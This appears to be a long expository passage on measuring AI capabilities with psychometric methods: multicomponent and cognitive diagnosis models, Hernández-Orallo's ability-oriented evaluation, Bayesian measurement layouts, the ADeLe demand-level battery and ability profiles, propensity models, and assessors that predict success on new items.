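If an item has two components, each of difficulty 0, a person with abilities 0 and 0 has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of answering correctly. A person with abilities 2 and −2 has the same average ability, but their chance is only 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.11. A compensatory model, which adds the two abilities before applying the Rasch formula, gives both people the same chance, 0.5 if the item's difficulty is 0. People with uneven abilities therefore provide the best evidence for choosing between the models, which can be hard to tell apart in a sample where each person's two abilities are about equal.

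Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, compare the dimensions that component models and traditional multidimensional item response models can estimate. Their *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* extends the non-compensatory approach to broad achievement tests, where different items involve different components. Benchmarks for AI systems also mix many kinds of items, and any predictor that combines a system's ability profile with an item's demand profile needs a rule for how far strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another.

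Cognitive diagnosis models replace continuous abilities with skills that a person either has or lacks. In a common version, someone with every skill that the Q-matrix lists for an item solves it unless they slip, and someone who lacks any of them fails unless they guess correctly. Yang and Embretson applied this approach to four items from the matrix test, each chosen to measure the skill of recognizing one kind of relation. They assumed that three of the skills come in a fixed order, so that nobody has a harder one without the easier ones, while the fourth, recognizing figure addition, can come at any point after the most basic relation. These assumptions permit eight of the sixteen possible patterns of right and wrong answers, and 88.6% of 818 young adults produced one of the eight.

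That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 82% of people would have produced a permitted pattern even if each person's answers were unrelated to one another. This estimate is calculated from the share of people who solved each item. The permitted patterns are common largely because the item for the hardest skill was much harder than the others. Yang and Embretson's formal tests of fit are better evidence. The simplest model, which used a single error rate of 9.3% for slips and guesses on all items, passed. But two models with other assumptions about errors also passed, so the results give little reason to prefer one account of the errors.

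In practice, such a model is used to diagnose individuals. For example, someone might solve every item except the one for the second-hardest of the three ordered skills. Under the simplest model, there is a 62% chance that this person has all four skills and slipped, and a 20% chance that they lack the two hardest skills and guessed the hardest item correctly. A teacher who took the wrong answer as proof of a missing skill would probably drill this person in something they already know.

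### Stenner's specification equation

Jack Stenner, Malbert Smith and Donald Burdick made a similar proposal in 1983, the year of Embretson's article on construct representation. They thought researchers had paid too much attention to differences between people's scores and too little to differences between items. They argued that a theory of a construct should lead to a specification equation, which predicts observed item difficulties from characteristics of the items. This equation is a regression like the one for the matrix test. If it predicts well, a test developer can use it to calibrate new items without trying them on anyone.

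The best-known equation of this type is the Lexile readability measure, which uses only word familiarity and sentence length. *One Fish, Two Fish* (1999) compares the Lexile measure and other readability equations with item difficulties calculated from students' responses to five types of reading items, including passages, gaps to fill in and pictures. This is a stronger test than fitting one equation to one type of item, because an equation that reflects only the habits of one test's writers should do badly on the others.

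However, an equation can predict difficulty without identifying what causes it. If an equation uses sentence length, an editor can lower the predicted difficulty by splitting "The ship turned back because the water had run out" into two sentences and dropping "because". In Kintsch's theory, this change could make the passage harder, because the reader has to infer the connection. Sentence length may predict difficulty well in ordinary prose, where long sentences tend to go with complicated ideas, but stop predicting it once writers shorten sentences to meet a target. Embretson's approach requires features that correspond to something the solver does, and a theory built on such features is more likely to keep predicting difficulty after this kind of editing.

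### When two Q-matrices fit equally well

A good fit supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories fit worse. Both of Yang and Embretson's accounts fit the matrix test reasonably well. In one, people fail because an item has too many relations to keep in memory. In the other, they fail because they don't recognize a certain kind of relation. A teacher would encourage note-taking in the first case and explain the relation in the second.

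Rival theories can even fit the data identically. Items A and B in the puzzle example each have one more element than they have rules. Suppose every item that people have tried does too. A theory in which only rules matter, with b = 0.9 × rules − 1.2, gives A and B difficulties of −0.3 and 0.6, and so does a theory in which only elements matter, with b = 0.9 × elements − 2.1. No number of responses to these items can distinguish the two Q-matrices. Responses to item C can, because it has four rules but only three elements. A person at θ = 1 has a 0.20 chance of solving it if only rules matter and a 0.60 chance if only elements do. If 110 of 200 such people solved it, that would be strong evidence against the first theory and compatible with the second.

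A new item cannot always distinguish between two theories. Suppose one theorist thinks that each rule adds 0.6 logits and each element 0.3. Another thinks that finding a rule adds 0.3 and that holding anything in memory, whether a rule or an element, adds another 0.3. The second theorist's Q-matrix has a column for rules and a column for rules plus elements. The two equations give the same difficulty for every combination of rules and elements, so testing new combinations cannot show which explanation is right. An experimenter could instead let people write down each rule as they find it. If the second theorist is right, and the notes remove the need to remember the rules, each rule should then add only 0.3 logits.

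## Hernández-Orallo's case for measuring abilities instead of task scores

To use the LLTM, a researcher needs a theory of one type of item and responses from many test-takers. Someone evaluating a new AI assistant usually has neither, because users will give it items of every type and the evaluator wants to know about this one system. Hernández-Orallo, of the Technical University of Valencia, took up this problem before language models made it common. In his lecture text *AI Evaluation* (2014), he contrasted task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does the task it was built for, with ability-oriented evaluation, which measures what the system could do or learn to do. He developed the text into a 2017 journal article and published his book *The Measure of All Minds* the same year.

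Hernández-Orallo connects task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation with two definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, which a researcher can check one task at a time. John McCarthy defined it as making intelligent machines. Hernández-Orallo thinks task-oriented evaluation is right for a chess program or a Mars rover's navigation system but fails for household robots and assistants, because users will adapt them to jobs the designers never considered.

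### Why a task score may not carry over

His argument has three premises:

1. People give general-purpose systems tasks that no benchmark contains.
2. A score on one set of tasks does not show how well a system will do on different tasks.
3. An ability measured against the demands of items does show this, for any item whose demands someone can rate.

If all three are true, evaluators of general-purpose systems should measure abilities.

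The trouble with scores is visible in the formula for an average score:

Φ = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here E[R(π, μ)] is the expected result of system π on task μ, and p(μ) is the weight of that task in the benchmark. Suppose a system drafts 90% of letters correctly but checks only 30% of contracts correctly. On a benchmark of 80% letters and 20% contracts, it scores 78%. In a law firm where those proportions are reversed, it will succeed 42% of the time. The firm can work this out if it knows both success rates. But if the firm also wants the system to summarize witness statements, which the benchmark lacks, changing the weights won't let it predict how well the system will do.

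In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo points out that computers surpassed people at chess in the late 1990s but took another 20 years to do so at Go, with completely different methods. A more extreme case is a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 to take IQ tests. It averaged 96 on twelve tests, close to the human average, with scores from 59 to 112.5. The program recognized a few kinds of problem that Sanghi and Dowe had seen beforehand and used a separate routine for each. It could do nothing else, and they said that it was not intelligent.

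These systems were all built for particular tasks, so they are weak evidence about language models, whose scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. But those correlations help people choose between systems, not identify which tasks the chosen system will fail.

The premise about abilities needs more support than his early definition provides. *AI Evaluation* defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. The ability is necessary for those tasks but may not be sufficient, just as driving requires spatial ability but may also require other abilities. This definition has no units, so nobody could use it to predict whether a system will solve a given item. IRT has units, but Hernández-Orallo objects that its difficulties depend on the population of test-takers rather than the nature of the item. He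 needed a scale that depends only on the items. Even with such a scale, abilities would carry over to new tasks only if items with the same demands were about equally hard for the system, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Difficulty as the effort of finding a solution

His first candidate for such a scale came from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In the 1990s he used this idea to design C-tests, made of letter series whose difficulty depends on the complexity of the simplest rule behind them. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) extended the approach to interactive tasks by basing difficulty on the complexity of an acceptable policy, a procedure that does the task well enough. *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*, a chapter of *The Measure of All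 Minds* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017), defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find the simplest acceptable policy.

The policy has to work for the whole task, because the shortest program that solves a single item may just print the answer. A program that prints "391" solves 17 × 23 without multiplying anything. If the task is to multiply any two numbers, the program needs a method for multiplying them.

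To count the steps, imagine a search through all possible programs, as Leonid Levin described in 1973. The search gives each program a share of the computing time that halves with every additional bit of length. It will therefore find a program of L bits that runs for t steps after roughly 2^L × t steps in total. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives

difficulty ≈ L + log₂ t

A policy of 20 bits that runs for 1,024 steps has a difficulty of 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30. In *Stochastic Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) applied this measure to tasks that involve chance, where a policy can do well on one trial and badly on the next.

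Difficulty in this sense does not change when stronger systems appear on a leaderboard, but it is very hard to compute. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every possible output, because some candidate programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Levin's search avoids this problem by counting running time as well as length, so it does not have to run any one program to the end before trying others. The number of steps doubles with each unit of difficulty. A difficulty of 30 means about a billion steps, which a laptop can run. A difficulty of 100 would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second, and any program that could answer questions about contracts would be far longer than 100 bits.

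Real benchmarks also lack the formal description that the search requires. An MMLU item has an answer key, but nobody has specified the full task it belongs to, so we can't check whether a candidate policy is acceptable. For the question about the second mayor of a small town, the task might be to name any mayor of any town. The shortest policy is then roughly a list of mayors, and its length has little to do with whether a particular system's training data covered this one. The definition measures the effort of a solver with no prior knowledge, so it doesn't fit a language model, which gets most of its knowledge in training before it sees the item.

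A single number would also hide differences between tasks. A 25-bit policy that runs for 32 steps has a difficulty of 30 too, although it is harder to discover and easier to carry out than the 20-bit policy. In *The Arrangement of Abilities*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) compares difficulty to the height of a task. To predict which of two equally difficult tasks a system will fail, an evaluator also has to know what kinds of ability each requires.

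### Where the list of capabilities came from

Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold listed 14 such abilities in a 2019 paper on "AI extenders", which are tools that people build into their own thinking. They merged five existing lists: the broad factors of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, the research areas of animal cognition, the main areas of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and two sets of competencies proposed for general AI. The merged list covers memory, attention and search, planning, comprehension and expression, communication, conceptualization and learning, quantitative and logical reasoning, emotion and self-control, modeling other minds, and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge and limits). It also includes four abilities for dealing with the physical world: visual processing, auditory processing, sensorimotor interaction and navigation.

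They kept two abilities apart if some system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one while failing at the other. This test is sensible but permissive. We can easily imagine a system that can add but not multiply, or one that understands text but can't write it, yet the list combines understanding and writing. The length of the list therefore depends a lot on their wish to keep it manageable, which Hernández-Orallo acknowledges was in tension with keeping the abilities distinct.

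He also sees a problem with borrowing categories from human psychology. Two quite different processes may count as one human ability because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, while similar processes may count as two abilities because different genes or parts of the brain handle them. These patterns need not hold in a machine. *AI Evaluation* gives the example of reaction time, which correlates with intelligence in people, though there is no obvious reason it should in computers.

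The mixed origin of the list reduces this problem, since an ability recognized by psychologists, animal researchers and AI researchers is less likely to be peculiar to humans. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* also argues for using dimensions from this literature because factors extracted from scores are valid only for the models and data that produced them. But a list that doesn't depend on a particular sample can still divide machine performance into the wrong categories. A better test is whether systems fail more often on items that demand more of one of these abilities.

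The first uses of the list could not provide this test. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) asked experts which abilities each AI benchmark involves, then measured how much research each ability was attracting. They did not add up the benchmark results, because these came from different systems on different scales. For example, 90% on an image benchmark and 570 points in Pac-Man have no meaningful average. In *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) used the abilities to link AI benchmarks to the tasks people do at work, and marked each ability as present or absent.

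Their marks amount to a Q-matrix of ones and zeros, which is enough to identify occupations that depend on abilities in which AI research is active. But the matrix cannot explain why one reading item is harder than another, because a parking sign and a peace treaty both get a one for comprehension. The DeLeAn (Demand-Level Annotation) rubrics, written instructions that Zhou and colleagues later used to rate benchmark items, replace these marks with levels.

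### Measurement layouts

If items have demand levels, an evaluator can ask how much of each ability a system has. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, did this for one system at a time with what they call measurement layouts. To build a layout, experts annotate the demands of each item, then list the abilities, biases and random noise that may affect a system's results. They also write equations, called linking functions, that describe how these combine with the demands to produce success or failure.

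Their first layout covers 69 simple tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents look for a reward in a simulated arena. The demands are the reward's distance, size and direction, and the abilities are navigation and vision. Leaving aside any preference for turning left or right, the chance of navigating to the reward is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − distance × (1 + behind/2))))

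where "behind" is 1 for a reward behind the agent, 0.5 for one to the side and 0 for one in front. Because distance has units, so does ability. If the arena were measured in meters, an agent with a navigation ability of 20 would reach a reward 20 meters in front of it half the time.

The agent Juohmaru, which solved 54% of the tasks, has an estimated navigation ability of 2.50. With a reward one unit in front of it, its chance of navigating successfully is 0.82. A reward three units behind it counts as 4.5 units away, which lowers the chance to 0.12. A similar equation gives the chance of seeing the reward from its size. The layout multiplies the two chances, as Embretson's multicomponent model does, because good navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward. If Juohmaru has a 0.62 chance of seeing the reward, its chance of success is 0.51 for the reward in front and 0.07 for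 the one behind, before an adjustment for noise.

The analyst then uses Bayesian inference to work backward from results to abilities. The analyst starts by treating every ability level within the possible range as equally probable, then raises the probability of the levels that would make the agent's actual successes and failures likely. For example, if an agent reaches large rewards at any distance but misses small ones, the most probable combination becomes high navigation ability and low visual ability. Burden and colleagues call this method triangulation, and it requires no data from other agents.

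Two agents in the competition had similar scores, solving 39% and 36% of the tasks, but their estimated abilities differed. The first had a navigation ability of 1.65 and a visual ability of 0.31, while the second had 0.25 and 1.07. A developer who trusted these estimates would improve the first agent's vision and the second agent's navigation. But 69 passes and failures are not much evidence. The standard deviation was 0.90 for the first agent's navigation estimate and 0.51 for the second agent's visual estimate.

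Burden and colleagues repeatedly held out a random 20% of the tasks and scored the layout's predictions on them by the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result. For agents that solved between 20% and 70% of tasks, the layout predicted results better than each agent's average success rate did. It had trouble with the best agents, and the published equations may explain why. Visual ability and the demand from reward size both run from 0 to 1.9, so the chance of seeing even the largest reward cannot exceed 1/(1 + exp(−1.9)), or 0.87. Yet several agents solved 99% of the tasks. Unless the program rescales these values, the layout has to underestimate such agents.

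The annotated demands and linking functions belong to what Embretson calls construct representation, because they are claims about how features of an item lead to success or failure. The ability estimates do not, because they are calculated by assuming those claims are true. Burden and colleagues also found that navigation and vision were correlated across the 68 agents. This finding is closer to nomothetic span, because the correlation depends on which agents entered the competition.

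A layout depends more on theory than the LLTM does, because the LLTM's weights are estimated from data. In the layout, a reward behind the agent counts as one and a half times as far away because the modelers chose that number. If they chose badly, part of the error will end up in the estimate of the agent's noise. The agent sparklemotion solved 36% of the tasks in a pattern that had little to do with distance or size, and its estimated noise was high. It may have behaved erratically, or it may have responded consistently to something that the layout omits. High noise in most of the agents would point to a fault in the theory, but an analyst who studies only one agent can't make that comparison.

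### Agents with known abilities

Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition agents, so Burden and colleagues also tried the method on invented agents. They used a test battery for object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. One team specified the abilities of 30 agents and simulated their results. A second team, which did not know the specified abilities, built a layout and inferred them from the results.

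The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness, such as poor navigation. The numerical estimates were less accurate, with a typical error (root mean square) of 0.28 for object permanence and 0.38 for handling ramps on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing 0.5 for every agent would give an error of 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly, and 0.50 if they were all 0 or 1. For the 13 agents whose design used only features in the layout, the error for object permanence was 0.13.

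One of the other agents had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The layout did not include task type, and the cup tasks were the only object permanence tasks without platforms. The second team therefore concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. A few cup tasks with platforms would have revealed the mistake.

The method also failed to detect the agents that the first team called fraudsters, which imitated object permanence with a simpler rule, such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. The layout is based on the assumption that an agent finds hidden rewards by keeping track of them, so any agent that finds them appears to have that ability. Embretson counted strategies as part of construct representation because of the possibility of such substitutes. To detect an agent using the last-visible rule, a test designer would need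 items where the rule and real object permanence lead to different places, such as one in which a ball rolls behind one screen and must have continued behind the next.

In this layout, the demand for object permanence is the number of hiding places multiplied by the time the reward is out of sight. Two places for six seconds should then be as demanding as four places for three seconds. This construct theory could be proved wrong, but the experiment with invented agents could not test it, because their results were simulated and no agent actually searched for hidden objects. The experiment shows how well the method recovers abilities when the theory behind the layout is roughly right.

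### From expert models to assessors

Burden and colleagues say that the biggest obstacle to using layouts is that they require detailed knowledge and careful test batteries. A layout with many abilities also needs many items. The problem is worse for language models, since there is no accepted account of how knowledge and reasoning combine in, say, a legal question. With 18 demand scales there are 153 pairs, and for each pair an expert would have to decide whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other.

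Hernández-Orallo and his collaborators also use assessors, which are separate models that predict whether a given system will succeed on a given item. To train an assessor, a researcher runs the system on several thousand items and records each success and failure. The assessor then learns to estimate the probability of success from a description of the item, which can be its text or its demand levels. It doesn't have to solve the item, much as a teacher can predict that a pupil will fail a question without working out the answer.

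In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Hernández-Orallo set out a scheme that covers both layouts and assessors. The evaluator estimates a system's result on an item from the system's capability profile and the item's problem profile. In a layout, experts write the equations that connect the profiles. An assessor needs no such equations, so researchers can train one for any system with enough recorded results. But it can rely on anything that correlates with success, including the style of a particular benchmark. An assessor that receives only demand levels can do this less than one that reads the item's full text. Researchers can also check whether its predicted chance of success falls as each demand rises, which a theory of difficulty based on those demands would imply.

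## From demand ratings to an ability profile of a model

Measurement layouts require experts to write equations for how demands combine. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by fitting a separate curve for each demand. They collected thousands of benchmark items, had a language model rate what each one requires, and calculated ability profiles for 15 language models from their successes and failures.

### The ADeLe battery

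The ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) battery consists of 16,108 rated items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. The mixture is uneven, according to the task counts in *ADeLe v1.0* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, supplies 5,431 items, about a third of the total. Another 3,102 items concern dates, durations and the order of events. The rest include chemistry problems, olympiad mathematics, medical calculations and law school admission questions.

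Every item has a level from 0 to 5 on each of 18 scales. Eleven scales cover capabilities such as attention, logical reasoning and social cognition, which is working out what other people believe and want. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. The DeLeAn rubrics describe each level and give examples. Suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for it might have level 4 for social cognition and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

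OpenAI's language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to the whole battery. Zhou and colleagues compared a sample of its ratings with levels that five people had set through a structured consensus procedure. Agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

### From results to an ability

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much natural science Meta's Llama-3.1-405B can draw on. Comparing its success rates on items at each level of natural-science knowledge would be misleading, because items that require more knowledge often require more reasoning too. Items that demand only natural-science knowledge would avoid this problem, but they are very rare. Covering every combination of levels on 19 dimensions (the 18 scales plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess) would take 6^19 items, or about 600 trillion.

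Zhou and colleagues therefore use what they call dominant slices. The slice for a given demand includes an item only if none of the item's other demands has a higher level. For example, a medical question about a 58-year-old man has level 2 for identifying relevant information but level 5 for applied-science knowledge. The slice for identifying relevant information excludes this question because a model that fails it may lack the medical knowledge. An item can belong to several slices if its highest demands are tied.

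The slice for natural science has 3,785 items, of which 57 are at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The next step is to calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve to the rates:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(s × (level − a)))

Here a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, and s is how steeply success falls around that level. Plotting this function against the demand level gives the model's characteristic curve. In the fit, all levels with at least 100 items have the same weight, and levels with fewer items have less. Zhou and colleagues also add an artificial point, a success rate of zero at level 20, and give it half the total weight.

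The curve for Llama-3.1-405B crosses 50% at 4.3, so the model's ability in natural science is 4.3. It may still fail items below that level. A model with ability a = 4 and slope s = 2 solves 88% of items at level 3, while one with the same ability and s = 0.3 solves only 57%. The ability profile lists the 18 abilities but not the slopes, so it doesn't distinguish these two models.

The formal definition of ability is the area under the curve from level 0 upward. When the curve starts near 100%, this area is almost the same as the 50% point. For example, with a 50% point of a = 4.3 and a slope of s = 1, the area is 4.31. The two differ more for weak models. With a = 1 and s = 0.5, the area is 1.95, nearly twice the 50% point. With a = −1 and the same slope, the model fails most items even at level 0 but has an ability of 0.95. Using the area prevents negative abilities, but a low ability no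 longer marks the level at which a model succeeds half the time.

Changing the mix of levels can change a model's average score without changing its ability. Llama-3.1-405B solves 62% of the 3,785 items. If someone repeated each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times, 349,500 of the 352,586 items would be at level 5, and Zhou and colleagues calculate that the average would fall below 40%. But the success rate at level 5 would stay the same, and so would the curve and the ability of 4.3. The ability also doesn't depend on the results of other AI systems.

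### What the profiles showed

The 15 models come from three families. Six are OpenAI models, from the early Babbage-002 to o1. Five are Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The other four are versions of the Chinese model Qwen, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation.

Abilities on the five knowledge scales depended mostly on model size and were lower in small and distilled models. Models that write out a chain of thought before answering did better in logical and quantitative reasoning. They were also better at identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, at social cognition. This held for distilled models with as few as 7 billion parameters.

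These comparisons are not controlled experiments. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o may differ in training data and methods as well as in their use of a chain of thought. The 15 models do not include the original Qwen models, so we cannot tell from the profiles how much distillation changed them. Running one model with and without a chain of thought would better isolate the chain of thought's effect.

The result on social cognition also rests on few items, only about 300, so Zhou and colleagues advise caution. The slice has just 13 items at its highest level, so one more success there raises the success rate by almost 8 percentage points. Most of the benchmarks require no social cognition, and items at level 0 can't show how success changes as the demand rises. A battery with nearly every item at level 3 would have the same problem, because the demand would vary too little to fit a reliable curve. Verbal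 expression has a similar problem at the top of its scale, where its slice has only one item at level 5.

Increasing a model's size brought smaller gains among the largest models in each family. Going from 90 to 405 billion parameters in Llama, or from 14 to 32 billion in the distilled models, raised nearly all abilities only slightly. Zhou and colleagues think ability curves show this better than average scores, which flatten near 100% regardless of the model's abilities. But each family provides only one such comparison, and the two Llama models come from different releases.

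The profiles of Babbage-002 and Davinci-002 can mislead in another way. Neither model was trained to follow instructions, and both often repeated the question instead of answering it. Their generally low abilities would look like many separate weaknesses to a reader, but the lack of instruction training may account for much of the failure.

All 15 models are now old. The distilled DeepSeek models, among the newest, date from January 2025. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* version, mentions gains by GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but it plots profiles only for the original 15. Each profile depends only on its own model's results, so age does not make it wrong, but findings about chain-of-thought models from 2024 may not hold for their successors.

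### How absolute the scale is

Zhou and colleagues call their scales absolute and describe abilities as values on a ratio scale. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, and four units are twice as much as two. The levels have a less direct meaning, based on how many people can solve an item. An item is at level 3 if a sample of 10³ people would have about a 95% chance of including someone who solves it, and at level 4 if the same chance would require 10⁴ people. About 3 people in 1,000 should therefore be able to solve a level-3 item, and about 3 in 10,000 a level-4 item.

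Each step up the scale thus means that about a tenth as many people can solve the item. This gives some meaning to differences between levels, but an ability of 4 is not twice an ability of 2 in any obvious sense. In practice, GPT-4o assigns levels by comparing items with descriptions and examples, without data on how many people could solve them. Items that equally few people can solve may also differ in difficulty for a language model, which may easily recall a rare fact but fail a simple spatial puzzle. The supplement by Zhou and colleagues acknowledges a related dispute in psychometrics, where critics point out that stretching a scale of latent abilities without changing their order produces an equally valid model.

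The estimates also depend on the mix of items in the battery. Suppose a model solves 60% of items that require level 4 of natural science and little else, but 30% of those that also require level 4 of logic. Both kinds belong in the natural-science slice. The model's success rate at level 4 is 54% if 80% of the slice's level-4 items are the easier kind, but 36% if only 20% are. Moving from the first mix to the second would lower its estimated ability in natural science, even though neither the model nor the ratings had changed. Repeating existing items in equal numbers, as in the Llama example, cannot reveal this dependence because it leaves the mix of other demands at each level unchanged.

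The slices also don't hold other demands constant. The rule limits the other demands to 2 or below at level 2, but excludes nothing at level 5, the top of the scale. Part of the fall in success along the natural-science curve may therefore come from reasoning or other demands that rise with the natural-science demand. Zhou and colleagues accept that their slices depend on the correlations between demands in the battery and that the estimates may be poorly calibrated when items are not pure.

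ADeLe-Light is a smaller battery of 6,179 items, made by removing 90% of the items whose demand profiles were very close to those of their neighbors. It produced ability profiles similar to those from the full battery, which suggests that the profiles don't depend much on the number of items. But the distribution of demands was also similar, so this is weak evidence about what would happen in a battery where demands for knowledge and reasoning occur together less often.

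The added zero at level 20 is reasonable, since a level-20 item would need a sample of 10²⁰ people, around a billion times as many as have ever lived. When success falls steeply, the zero hardly affects the curve, which would be close to zero at level 20 anyway. It matters much more when the observed success rates are nearly flat. Suppose a model solves 85%, 84%, 83% and 82% of items at levels 2 to 5. A logistic curve fitted to these rates alone reaches 50% at about level 26. A least-squares fit that includes the zero and gives it half the weight reaches 50% at about level 8.5. Moving the zero to level 10 would lower this to about 6. The estimated ability then depends more on where the analyst puts the zero than on the model's observed success rates.

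Strong models are the most likely to have ability estimates that go beyond the battery's levels. OpenAI's o1 solved 84.3% of the battery, and the best models still had success rates well above zero at level 5. Several of their abilities are above 5, but the rubrics put everything from 5 upward into one category. An ability of 7 implies that the model would solve half of the items at level 7. Checking this would require defining levels 6 and 7 and finding items for them. Until then, an ability above 5 is an extrapolation, and for a model that solves most level-5 items it is safer to report that its ability lies beyond the battery's range.

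The added zero can also hide evidence against the demand scales. If a scale captures what makes items hard, success rates should fall as the level rises. Among the items on which each demand dominates, Zhou and colleagues found a negative correlation between level and success on every scale except spatial reasoning. On 14 scales the correlation was stronger than 0.25 in size. This supports most of the scales, since the ratings came from the items and could have turned out to be unrelated to success. Zhou and colleagues attribute the exception to the battery's thin coverage of spatial reasoning. But the fitted curve for spatial reasoning falls anyway, because it has to approach zero at level 20. Readers should therefore interpret the abilities together with the success rates behind them.

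### Matching profiles to jobs

Employers might use ability profiles to decide which tasks to give to an AI system. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, developed a procedure for this. They rated benchmark items on their own set of 18 capabilities, grouped into memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills. Their scales leave out the specialist knowledge that ADeLe measures. Employers can usually assume that applicants for the same job share the basic capabilities and differ mainly in specialist knowledge, but they cannot assume that an AI system has those basic capabilities.

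They tested their method on synthetic agents, as Burden and colleagues had done with layouts, and then profiled six AI systems. Results varied more between capabilities than between model families. Current systems may share the same strengths and weaknesses, but the rubrics could also produce this pattern. If level 3 on a memory scale is stricter than level 3 on a communication scale, every system will seem to have a weak memory. Comparing systems on a single scale avoids this problem.

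To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was for their work. They used a survey because most jobs have no collection of tasks to rate with the same rubrics, which would have been more direct, and employees could not rate everything they do. The answers from different kinds of work converged on a common core of capabilities.

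However, an ability's importance to a job differs from the level the job requires. A hotel receptionist and a hostage negotiator may both rate social cognition as most important to their work, but the negotiator probably needs far more of it. A system with moderate social cognition would get the same credit for both jobs. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't test whether a system meets the level a task requires, and they recommend using the scores to choose tasks for a trial. The scores therefore support a weaker claim than an ADeLe profile, which can be used to predict success or failure on a particular item.

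### Tendencies as well as abilities

An ability profile treats failure as a shortage of some capability. But a cautious model may decline to answer a question it could have answered correctly, so its knowledge will seem lower than it is. More caution would make this worse, while too little would lead the model to guess when it should admit ignorance. Curves that only rise with ability cannot represent caution, because a model can have too much of it.

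Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the approach to such tendencies, which they call propensities. Each item has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and a system tends to succeed if its propensity θ lies between them. The basic formula multiplies two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

P = A × 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − b_l))) × 1/(1 + exp(−k(b_u − θ)))

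Here k is the steepness of both curves, and A is a correction factor. Suppose a system that prefers red to blue has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot has $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red may lead to the wrong choice. If the blue pot has $200 instead, only a strong preference will lead to the wrong choice. The second item therefore has a wider band of acceptable propensities.

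Without the correction, a narrow band would lower the chance of success even for an ideal system. With k = 1 and limits one unit above and below the system's propensity, the product of the two curves is 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the curves steeper for narrow bands and choose A so that the chance of success is 1 at the center of the band and close to 0.5 at its limits. If the upper limit moves to infinity, the falling curve disappears and the formula becomes an ordinary item response model, in which more of the trait is always better.

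They used GPT-4.1 to rate the limits on scales from −3 to 3 for four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. The items were deliberately easy, so that most failures would come from a propensity rather than a lack of capability. They then pushed models from six families toward one extreme or the other and measured how far each had moved. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

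This is good evidence that the method detects propensities researchers have deliberately shifted. A model's ordinary tendencies may be weaker and harder to separate from its abilities, particularly on difficult items, where a wrong answer could come from overconfidence or ignorance. The improvement in prediction also suggests that the demand scales in a capability profile don't cover the causes of some failures.

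## How well demand profiles predict success on new items

If demand levels capture what makes items hard, they should help predict whether a system will solve an item it has never attempted. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training assessors for each of the 15 language models they had profiled.

### Three kinds of assessor

The assessor that uses demand levels is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree sorts items with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the level for logical reasoning is above 3 and, if so, whether the level for formal-science knowledge is above 2. The answers divide the training items into groups, and the tree's prediction for a new item is the success rate in the new item's group. Because later questions depend on earlier answers, the forest can learn how demands combine without experts having to supply equations.

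The forest receives only 19 numbers for each item, not its text. Eighteen are the demand levels, and the other is unguessability, which runs from 0 for an answer that the question reveals to 100 for one that nobody could guess.

Zhou and colleagues compared this forest with two assessors that do use the text. One is another random forest, which takes GloVe embeddings as input. These are lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that tend to occur near them. The other is a Llama language model that they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success from the question itself.

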